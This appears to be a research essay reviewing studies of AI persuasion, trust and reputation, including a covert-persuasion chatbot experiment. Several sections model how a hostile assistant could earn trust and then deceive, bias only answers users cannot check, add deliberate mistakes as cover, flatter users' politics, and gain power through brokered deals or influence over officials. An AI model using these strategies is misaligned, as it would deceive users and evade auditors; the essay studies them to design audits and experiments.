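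Trust still depends on the task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. Their average trust was lowest for drafting an email (3.10) and highest for a recommendation (3.95). They also wanted to approve the agent's work much more for the email (4.65) than for the recommendation (2.50), probably because a sent email is hard to take back, whereas they could ignore a recommendation. Twenty students are too few to settle much, but this pattern would help an AI that tries to persuade people. They may be least guarded when an AI only offers an opinion, because they feel the decision remains theirs.

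People's judgments of someone's politics can also affect how they judge that person's unrelated skills. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants learned by trial and error to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". They saw answers from four sources, supposedly other people, and whether each answer was right. Between shapes, they saw the same sources' views on political statements. They then chose whose advice to see on new shapes, with a bonus supposedly depending on their performance.

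| Source's politics | Actual accuracy on shapes | Rated competence on shapes | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed with participant | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Mostly agreed with participant | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Mostly disagreed | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| Mostly disagreed | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Participants preferred a source who shared their politics but was guessing over a skilled source who did not. In a second experiment with 101 people, the same overall bias appeared, but this particular preference was no longer statistically clear. Only people who could reliably tell which sources shared their politics went on to choose between sources (97 of 154 in the first experiment), which may have made the bias look larger than it is in the general population.

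The reputation argument depends on trust carrying over in the opposite direction, from a skill such as tax advice to politics. Marks and colleagues didn't test whether people adopted the political opinions of sources who were good at the shape task. They did check whether skilled sources seemed more similar to the participant. They found no overall effect, although among like-minded sources the skilled one seemed slightly more similar.

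These results suggest that if an assistant defends a political view its user dislikes, she may think less of its tax advice, even if that advice is as good as ever. An assistant trying to persuade her might avoid this by first agreeing with her on most political questions, which would raise her general opinion of its abilities and make an occasional disagreement less damaging.

### What a famous proof supports

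Much of AI's reputation now comes from achievements that most users cannot judge for themselves. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

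Suppose the woman with the tax deduction learns that her assistant runs on the same model, and then asks it about compulsory voting. The proof is excellent evidence that the model can carry out long and difficult reasoning, even though Alpöge guided it part of the way. She can reasonably expect it to find a gap in an argument or a conflict between two of her opinions. She has less reason to expect it to be right about how fines affect turnout, because that depends on messy evidence from real elections.

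The proof isn't evidence that Claude is honest. Mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude, because Lean would have rejected a false step. A hostile AI that wanted to impress people would have produced the same proof as a friendly one, so the proof doesn't make either more likely. The same is true of working code and other results that people can check easily. An AI's most impressive achievements often come from these fields, where it would gain little by lying.

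A record of scored forecasts is more relevant to politics. If an AI had forecast 1,000 events better than the best human forecasters, people would have good reason to take seriously its estimate of how a voting law would affect turnout, particularly if some of those events were elections. However, most scored forecasts concern the next few months, and a voting law may take years to have its full effect.

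Such a record would also be weak evidence of whether the AI lies on the few questions it cares about. With the Brier score, an adviser that believes the probability is q but reports p worsens its expected score on that question by (p − q)². Suppose it reports 80% instead of its true estimate of 50% on ten of the 1,000 questions. Each lie worsens its score on that question by 0.09 on average, so its overall score worsens by 0.0009, much less than the score would vary by luck. A trusted forecaster might avoid even that penalty, because its lie can change the outcome. If it falsely gives a candidate almost no chance, donors and volunteers may give up, and the candidate may then lose.

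Skill at reasoning or forecasting does not settle whether it is fair to fine people for not voting. A good reasoner can tell a supporter of fines that her argument would also justify compulsory jury service, and a good forecaster can tell her who would end up paying the fines. She still has to decide how much weight to give to turnout and how much to the freedom to stay at home. People who disagree about compulsory voting often start from different values, whereas mathematicians start from agreed axioms.

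Some people think that moral questions have right answers, and they may expect a better reasoner to find those answers more often. This is reasonable, but it assumes a view of morality that the Riemann proof does not support. No one could confirm the expectation from the AI's record either, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to score the AI against. The woman could sensibly accept the assistant's estimate that fines would raise turnout by ten points, and still judge its case that the fines are fair only by the arguments it gives.

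People may not carefully separate questions about logic, turnout and fairness, especially when one fluent answer covers all three. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of participants about an AI's mathematical achievements, then showing everyone the same three statements from it, one on each subject.

### New models under an old name

The assistant that helped with last year's tax return may run on a different model this year, and the new model then starts with the reputation the earlier one earned. A model can also change without changing its name, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI's April 2025 update made it more flattering.

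Users can usually expect a new version to be about as capable as the last, because companies test new models and have little reason to release one that is worse overall. But it can still be worse at a particular task, and users could take a long time to notice if they revise their estimates as slowly as the participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

Trust in motives is harder to justify carrying over to a new model. The company's past conduct is as relevant to the new model as to the old one if the worry is that the company will slant its assistant. But if the worry is that a model has aims of its own, training a new one could produce different aims. In the earlier example, a user thought there was a 60% chance that her assistant was friendly, and raised this to 75% after two years without a betrayal. If a new model's aims have nothing to do with the old one's, she should go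 back to 60%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the aims carried over, her estimate should be about 68%. A user who doesn't know that the model has changed will stay at 75%.

In Sobel's theory, the main drawback of building a reputation is that a hostile adviser must first give good advice. A hostile new model would also avoid this, because the previous model has already given that advice.

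Companies could measure how much trust users carry over from an old model to its replacement. They could prominently tell a random half of their long-standing users that the model had been replaced, then compare how often each half took the new model's advice. If the announcement made no difference, users would be trusting the name and not the model. Distrust spreads from one AI system to another after a failure, so trust probably does too, at least sometimes.

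Someone could also buy a reputation by taking over the company and keeping the assistant's name. Under the earlier numbers for betrayal, future trust is worth 19 to an owner who plans to stay honest. A buyer who could gain 30 from a single deception, perhaps just before an election, could outbid that owner. Users would have two years of good advice from the assistant under its previous owner, but no record of the buyer's conduct.

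## What studies lasting weeks have found

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to measuring how far someone who bought a trusted assistant just before an election could sway its regular users. The researchers built a chatbot, gave people a month to get used to it, and then had it covertly argue with some of them for eight weeks. Other studies lasting days or weeks have mostly measured how people felt about a chatbot or whether they took its advice, not whether it changed their opinions.

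### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez and colleagues emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a platform that worked much like ChatGPT. Those who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Over those weeks, their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

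The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the person had brought up something related, such as jobs or taxes. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

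The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. An effect in standard deviations (SD) is the size of the change divided by the usual spread of answers.

| | Stealth, over eight weeks | Overt, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
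| Words about UBI in a typical conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mention the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot still mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Over the eight weeks, it clearly argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, and those arguments were short.

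The researchers estimated the effect on people who encountered the argument by dividing the overall effect by the share of people the secret instruction had exposed to it. The result was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI a month earlier. The estimate rose to 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect, among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. That figure is rough, because people who discuss the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't.

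The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but they dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months, so the tenfold gap may partly come from comparing a fresh effect with an older one.

The evidence doesn't suggest that more exposure makes a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first month to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest (1.9 versus 0.8), but their opinions moved no further. Both numbers are too small to show much about the effect of 50 conversations.

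### What slanting the chatbot cost

Some users noticed something was wrong. The stealth group rated the platform as more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and were less willing to keep using it (by 0.14 points) or recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points). These differences were small, as was the change in opinion that the persuader produced.

Their reported trust in the platform did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The message count is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because the researchers paid everyone who held at least ten conversations a week. A company that tracked only the trust ratings would have concluded that slanting its assistant had no downside, even though some users had become more willing to leave.

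This is a bad tradeoff for an operator, but a persuader with no stake in the product might accept it, especially if it needed the users for only a few weeks before a vote.

Velez and colleagues conclude that single-conversation experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. This is persuasive as a point about stealth. They cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

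But reputation may matter most in those rare conversations. A person who asks her assistant how to vote wants an answer, and she may be asking because the assistant has been right before. Since she raised the subject, the assistant doesn't have to hide its argument in a conversation about something else. If a service had 100 million conversations a week, 0.01% would be 10,000 such requests. That is too few to move most national elections, but an assistant that had earned the trust of people who make important decisions would not need many requests to have a large effect.

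### Whether familiarity made the chatbot more persuasive

All three groups had spent the same month getting to know the platform, so the experiment could not show what that month contributed. The closest thing to a test is to split the stealth group and its controls by whether people had trusted the platform before the persuasion began. The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among those who had and 0.021 SD among those who hadn't. This difference is consistent with the reputation argument, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

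This result leaves open whether trust makes a difference. A p-value of 0.38 on a gap of 0.039 SD implies a standard error of about 0.044, so the data are compatible with trust making the effect about 0.13 SD larger, several times the whole stealth effect, or about 0.05 SD smaller. The researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.039 SD, and even a clear result would have shown only a correlation.

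The overt conversation doesn't fill this gap. It took place inside the final survey, with a chatbot that participants had not used before, so the large effect came from an unfamiliar chatbot and the small one from a familiar one. But the two chatbots also differed in how openly they argued, how much they wrote and how soon the researchers measured the result. The study did not test an overt argument about UBI with the familiar assistant, or the stealth treatment with an unfamiliar one.

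The platform's models could persuade people about UBI. Before the launch, the researchers gave 1,000 people recruited online either a single conversation about UBI with one of the models or a chat about something else. DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, moved opinion by 0.56 SD, and Claude Sonnet 5, the advanced option, moved it by 0.82 SD. These people had no history with the chatbot, yet their opinions moved further than those of the platform's regular users did in their overt conversation. The two samples differed in too many ways for this comparison to count against the reputation argument, but the experiment shows that an AI can shift opinion this much without a track record.

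A side experiment during the familiarisation month gives a better idea of how persuasive the familiar assistant could be when people were already discussing the subject. For nine days in July, the researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media. For a random half, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The rest received a balanced account. Of the 4,423 people assigned to either version, 2,922 answered the survey that week.

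The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The gap fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for about five more weeks, and then shrank to 0.03. This effect was far larger than that of the stealth asides about UBI, although the assistant hid its purpose in both cases. The main difference is probably that people here had a whole conversation about the topic. The balanced version may also have contributed to the gap, since it told people about harms and so could have pushed them the other way.

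Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Agreement that the law should ban children under 16 from social media didn't change detectably. People seem to have accepted the assistant's account of the evidence without adopting the policy view it might support. A persuader could still achieve a lot with that influence alone, since what people believe about the evidence shapes what they are willing to vote for later.

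Like the main experiment, this one had no group that talked to an unfamiliar chatbot. It shows that a familiar assistant can shift beliefs with a one-sided account, but an unfamiliar one might have shifted them just as much.

### How people's opinion of a chatbot changes with use

The first premise of the reputation argument is easier to study over several weeks than the second, because researchers can ask people the same questions repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this with 992 people who talked to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. To find out whether people respond differently to a chatbot that has information about them, they compared three versions. One had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and the third had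 neither.

Ratings rose from day to day in all three groups. Per session, the chatbot's perceived competence rose by 0.15 SD, closeness to it by 0.19 SD, and people's reported readiness to act on its advice by 0.08 SD. These SDs exclude lasting differences between people, so the figures are larger than they would be with the usual SD.

The chatbot without memory was no better on the fifth day than on the first, and participants did not rate its responses as more appropriate on later days, but they did come to see it as more competent. Some of them may have tried its suggestions and found that they worked. But nobody told them whether the advice was good, and that is hard to find out with relationship advice, so much of the rise may have come from familiarity. If so, a bad adviser could gain nearly as much from regular use as a good one, at least where people can't check its advice. Akbulut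 and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the same surveys without using the chatbot, so they cannot rule out that ratings rose for some other reason.

Giving the assistant information about the user added little. People felt no closer to the personalised versions than the third group felt to theirs, and on the first day they were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing to take the advice. The researchers suggest that a stranger who already seems to know you can feel presumptuous. An assistant that had spent two years learning about a user would not have this problem, because the user would know where its information came from.

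After the five days, participants said they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the groups, including the one whose chatbot had no information about them, participants were less comfortable asking people than they had been at the start of the study. Someone who stops asking friends about her problems is less likely to hear that the assistant was wrong.

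A rise over five days may not continue for a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

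At first, people found the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Warmth made little difference to how helpful people rated the AI.

People nevertheless became more attached to the AI over the month, in the sense that they felt sadder when their conversations ended, but they also felt less understood by it. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to it once. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

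The researchers also measured reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. Making the AI warm raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100. The subject of the conversations made more difference. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 7 points higher than those who discussed British policy after the first week, and 10 points higher after the fourth. If reliance grows mainly when people discuss their own problems, an assistant seeking political influence would do well to start by helping with personal matters, such as a divorce or a difficult boss. But the trial's measures of attachment don't show whether that reliance would carry over to the assistant's political opinions.

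*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a published dataset of 3,080 conversations with AI models that includes measures of both trust and opinion change. 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about maths, or health misinformation) with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Before each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models. Afterwards, they said how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity connected with the topic.

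With these data, researchers can check whether someone whose trust rises between the first and second weeks also reports a larger change of opinion in the second. That would be better evidence than comparing trusting people with suspicious ones, because it compares each person with themselves. It would still not be proof, since a good conversation could increase both trust and the change of opinion. The questionnaire also asked about language models in general, not the one a participant was using. Participants judged for themselves how much their opinion had changed, which is less reliable than asking for the opinion before and after.

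The models were instructed to point out fallacies in users' arguments, not to win people over to a particular position, and the website encouraged users to challenge the models in return. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed all four conversations. Following the same 770 people throughout prevents dropouts from creating a false rise in trust, but people willing to argue with an AI four times may not be typical.

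### Doing what the AI recommends

An AI can change what people do after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

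Reputation has limited room to raise these rates. If about three-quarters of people already act on advice from a single conversation, two years of good service could add 24 percentage points at most. But the rate is probably inflated. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice, although they had only chatted with it about their hobbies. Much of the advice may have been easy to follow or matched what people already intended to do, and some people may have said they followed it to please the researchers. Reputation could matter more for advice that people would otherwise resist.

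Luettgau and colleagues raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, by giving the AI personal information about the user, without any shared history. A real assistant collects such information over months, so part of any advantage it had over a stranger might come from knowing more about the user rather than from the user trusting it more. An experiment on reputation would have to give both assistants the same information to separate the two effects.

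Following advice about one's own health also differs from doing something that serves the adviser. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied the latter using a harmless imitation of a scam in which criminals befriend people online before asking for money. Twenty-two volunteers each exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app.

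The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the AI's lead in reliability ratings could have been due to chance. A week of friendly attention apparently made people fond of the AI without giving them much reason to think it dependable.

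With only 22 people, even a large difference in compliance is weak evidence. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the first app. The human partners had six hours of training, far less experience than a professional scammer has. Neither partner asked anyone to install an app on the first day, so Gressel and colleagues could not show how much the intervening week contributed to either compliance rate. The study also compared an AI friend with a human friend, whereas testing the reputation argument requires comparing an AI friend with an AI stranger.

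A three-week trial with 1,400 American adults was better designed to separate the effects of time from those of the chatbot's behaviour. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned people to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems of their choice. The trial mainly studied how this affected people's relationships with one another, and its central finding about flattery is in the title. The researchers also recorded what participants did as a result of the advice, and asked every week whether they would rather take personal advice from an AI or a human. With a political argument added to the last conversation, the trial would also have tested whether several weeks of flattery make an AI more persuasive.

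### The experiment that is missing

The table compares these studies. None of them randomly varied how much people trusted the AI, although some varied things that might affect trust, such as its warmth or memory.

| Study | Length | What the researchers varied | What they measured at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, main experiment | Four weeks of ordinary use, then eight of persuasion | Stealth, overt or no persuasion | Opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD for stealth, 0.36 for overt |
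| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Nine days within the first month | Slanted or balanced account | Opinion of social media | 0.17 SD, falling to 0.10 after three weeks |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Four weekly conversations | AI model and topic | Self-reported opinion change, imaginary gift | Data for others to analyse |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | What the AI knew about the user | Views of the AI, readiness to take advice | Both rose in every group |
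| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmth, memory and subject | Attachment, reliance, wellbeing | Attachment grew as the appeal of warmth faded |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Flattery, challenge, neither or no AI | Views of human relationships | Flattery made human contact less satisfying |
| Gressel and colleagues | Seven days | Human or AI partner | Trust, installing an app | 46% complied with the AI, 18% with a human |
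| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after two to three weeks | Advice or hobbies, and the style of advice | Whether people followed the advice | 75.6%, against 59.5% for hobbies |

The longer trials gave people time to form a relationship with an AI but did not control whether its advice turned out well, so they are better evidence about familiarity and affection than about a track record. Jones and colleagues did control whether the AI had been right or wrong, but gave it no more than 20 minutes to build a record.

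Researchers could make the missing comparison quite cheaply on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. After a month of ordinary use, every participant would have the same overt conversation about UBI. A random half would have it with the assistant they knew, under its usual name, and the rest with an apparently new one. Both assistants would use the same model, instructions and information about the user. Judging by how precisely Velez and colleagues measured the effect of their overt conversation, about 400 to 600 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD advantage for the familiar assistant.

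That would measure the effect of familiarity. To measure the effect of a track record, the researchers would also have to vary the quality of the assistant's answers during the first month, which they could do with harmless factual questions and feedback, as Jones and colleagues did. A second survey a month after the political conversation would then show whether opinions last longer when they come from an adviser with a good record, particularly if people are still using that adviser.

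## What would change with a far more capable AI

In the studies that lasted weeks, people used ordinary chatbots for about a month. A far more capable assistant could be right for years about nearly everything a user could check, and could predict which answers the user would check. Some of the limits on today's systems would then weaken, but certain kinds of lies by the assistant would also become easier to catch.

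### Being right nearly all the time

An assistant that is right more often deserves more trust, and its users have less reason to check it. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and her assistant, whose mistakes are independent of hers, answers correctly 80% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is the one who is right is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

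When a user looks into a disagreement with the weaker assistant, she will find the assistant wrong 37% of the time. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Suppose following wrong advice is 20 times as bad for her as the effort of checking. Checking is then worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong in more than 5% of disagreements, so she should keep checking the weaker assistant but stop checking the stronger one.

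Greater capability benefits a hostile assistant. In the earlier betrayal condition, a lie that the listener was certain to notice had to be worth more than 19 periods of trust. If better advice doubles the value of the listener's continued trust but cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the threshold falls to 3.8 periods, measured at the original value of trust.

However, a very accurate adviser's lies are easier to detect, because it makes few honest mistakes that they could be confused with. In an earlier example, a listener needed about 320 checked answers to identify an adviser that lied one time in ten, because even an honest one was wrong 20% of the time. If an honest adviser would be wrong only 1% of the time, she needs about 20, which at one check a week takes five months instead of six years. Such accuracy also removes her reason to check, but a few suspicious people who kept checking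 and published what they found could protect everyone else.

A hostile AI could regain some cover for its lies by making deliberate mistakes, but it would lose some trust. It could also lie only where nobody can check.

Users would also have more to lose. Someone whose assistant is right 80% of the time probably still has an accountant, but she might let the accountant go if the assistant were right 99% of the time. If she then found that it had deceived her, she would have nobody else to ask and wouldn't know which of its answers from the past two years to redo.

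### Answers that nobody will check

Suppose an assistant gives a user 1,000 answers, and she can check 600 of them. The assistant biases 50 answers, all among the 400 she can't check. She could verify all 600 and find nothing wrong, and her trust would grow as she did.

Now suppose an auditor picks 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, after the assistant has given them. Treating each pick as independent, the chance that the audit includes at least one biased answer is

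1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The assistant can't avoid a random audit by predicting what the user will do, because it can't predict which conversations will be drawn. Since the audit uses real conversations, there are also no test questions for the assistant to recognise. But the auditor needs access to those conversations, which are private and held by the operator. If the operator is the persuader, it may choose which ones to hand over.

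The bigger difficulty is that an auditor may not recognise a biased answer when she reads it. If she recognises each one with probability d, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.05d)⁵⁰.

| Chance of recognising a biased answer | Chance that an audit of 50 finds one | Answers needed for a 92% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 50 |
| 50% | 72% | About 100 |
| 20% | 39% | About 255 |
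| 10% | 22% | About 510 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

False alarms make the bias harder to detect. Suppose the auditor recognises 20% of biased answers but also mistakes 2% of fair ones for biased. In a sample of 50, she would flag an average of 1 answer from an honest assistant and 1.45 from the biased one. She would need about 1,700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the biased assistant with a 5% risk of accusing an honest one. This user doesn't have that many, so the auditor would have to combine several users' conversations.

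Recognizing biased answers probably gets harder as AI improves. The biased answers are by assumption the ones that are hard to check, and a skilled persuader can slant an answer by leaving something out while keeping every sentence true. The name-swapping test described earlier avoids this problem, but the auditor has to guess which names matter.

### One reputation shared by a billion people

An accountant who advises 500 clients a year takes 20 years to build a record of 10,000 cases. An AI that answered one question a day from each of a billion people would give 10,000 answers in under a second. If its good answers became widely known, each new user could start with more evidence of its ability than anyone has ever had of an accountant's.

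Being widely known also hurts a dishonest AI, because everyone hears about it when the AI is exposed. If a billion people know the AI by name, it can't start over with people who haven't heard of it, as a swindler can by moving to another town after a client finds him out.

But scale would also make dishonesty harder to prove. If a billion users each asked one question a day, an assistant that was right 99.99% of the time would still give 100,000 wrong answers daily, and journalists would soon stop reporting them. A user who proved that it had told her something false about a candidate would have found just one of those errors. To damage the assistant's reputation for honesty, someone would have to show that the errors favoured one side, and no single user would see enough conversations to do that.

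### Advising people in power

An AI that advises officials might need to persuade very few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how a superintelligent AI might gain political power, argues this from history. Dictators have taken over countries by human means, so an AI could back several ambitious people at once and drop the ones who made no progress. It could also wait for an opportunity, such as the war that gave Lenin his chance after years of failure. The essay suggests the heads of AI companies as natural first targets because their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to a vast number of people.

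The essay also reports an opposing view from its author's friend, who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice when somebody is gaining influence and push back. People also adapt to new tricks in a way that software doesn't. A commenter added that evolution selected humans for persuading one another but not for mathematics, so it may be harder for an AI to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics. The historical examples are also a selected sample, since the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail.

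An official's other advisers are part of that pushback. Suppose a minister has five human advisers, each with an independent 30% chance of noticing that an AI's recommendation is bad. The chance that at least one notices the problem is 83%. If four of them prepared their briefings with the same AI and so never notice, that chance falls to 30%.

An adviser who notices that the AI is wrong would still have to persuade the minister. If the AI was right in 19 of its last 20 disagreements with her staff, the rule used earlier for counting good answers gives it a 91% chance of being right in the next one. She would therefore have good reason to overrule her staff even when they were right. Their warning would help more if it came with evidence she could judge for herself, such as a phone call to the person the AI had accused.

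### Influence without lies

These arguments assume that the persuader eventually deceives someone. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, August 2026) argues that an AI could gain great influence without deceiving anyone. On this view, the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is.

A persuader who can offer only its own help will soon run out of deals that benefit both sides. Binder's solution is to act like a market maker in finance, who is always ready to buy or sell and earns the difference between the two prices. A persuader at the centre of a network can learn what each person wants and has to offer, arrange exchanges between them, and take a share of the benefit. The opportunities grow quickly with the size of the network, because 10 people form 45 possible pairs and 1,000 people form almost 500,000.

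Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal power and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. The Senate gave out its 203 committee places largely by seniority, so many senators preferred someone else's place to their own. Johnson persuaded them to swap. They got better committees, and they knew that they owed this to Johnson and that displeasing him might lose them future favours. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, so his power didn't depend on their thinking he was a good man.

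An AI could do this with far more people. As it became known for solving problems, more people would bring it theirs, and what they told it would help it find more deals. It could gain influence without ever having to sacrifice this reputation. Its record would stay clean because it had done nothing its users would object to, and an audit for false answers would find none. But if ten deals would suit a user equally well, the AI could propose the one that added most to its own influence.

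Binder thinks such influence can be dangerous even when everyone gains from their own deal. Suppose an AI offers each of a million people a deal worth $500 to them. Each deal also makes the AI a little more powerful, which does $1,000 of harm spread evenly over all million people. Anyone who accepts gains $500 and loses a tenth of a cent from their own deal. If everyone accepts, each person gains $500 but loses $1,000, and no single person could have prevented this by refusing.

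One reader objected that exaggeration persuades better than honesty, noting that public health officials have spent years giving people accurate reasons to exercise, while fad diets spread by themselves. A defender of the essay replied that exercise is a bad deal by the standards people act on, since the benefits may be 30 years away, and that liars lose credibility with people they deal with repeatedly. This reply makes the theory hard to test. If a person's interests are whatever she acts on, almost any successful persuasion will look like a good deal for her. Asking people a year later whether they were glad they had agreed would be a more independent measure.

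### Why AI persuasion has had so little visible effect

If AI already out-persuades champion debaters, it should have left some trace in politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found very little evidence of one. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

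The canvassing figures are the most informative evidence here. We can learn little about conversational AI from the election results, because an ad can't answer objections. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain from the ads.

Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention, and that they trust the AI by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader*, similarly thinks that persuasiveness is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The AI itself is cheap, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes toward getting an audience.

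Forethought's articles start from the same gap between laboratory and real-world results. In October, Linch gave more weight to the weak real-world effects than to the experiments, and placed AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. In December, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gave the same estimate for real-world settings, explicitly including sustained relationships and building movements. Linch notes that people in jobs that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, and much less than programmers have.

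There is little disagreement about the present. Linch expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future, in the sense of being better at politics than Bill Clinton but unable to hypnotise people. Linch also considers persuasion at this level a key ability in many of the earliest ways AI could take control from humans, although, according to the December article, fully automated AI research now seems somewhat more likely to come first.

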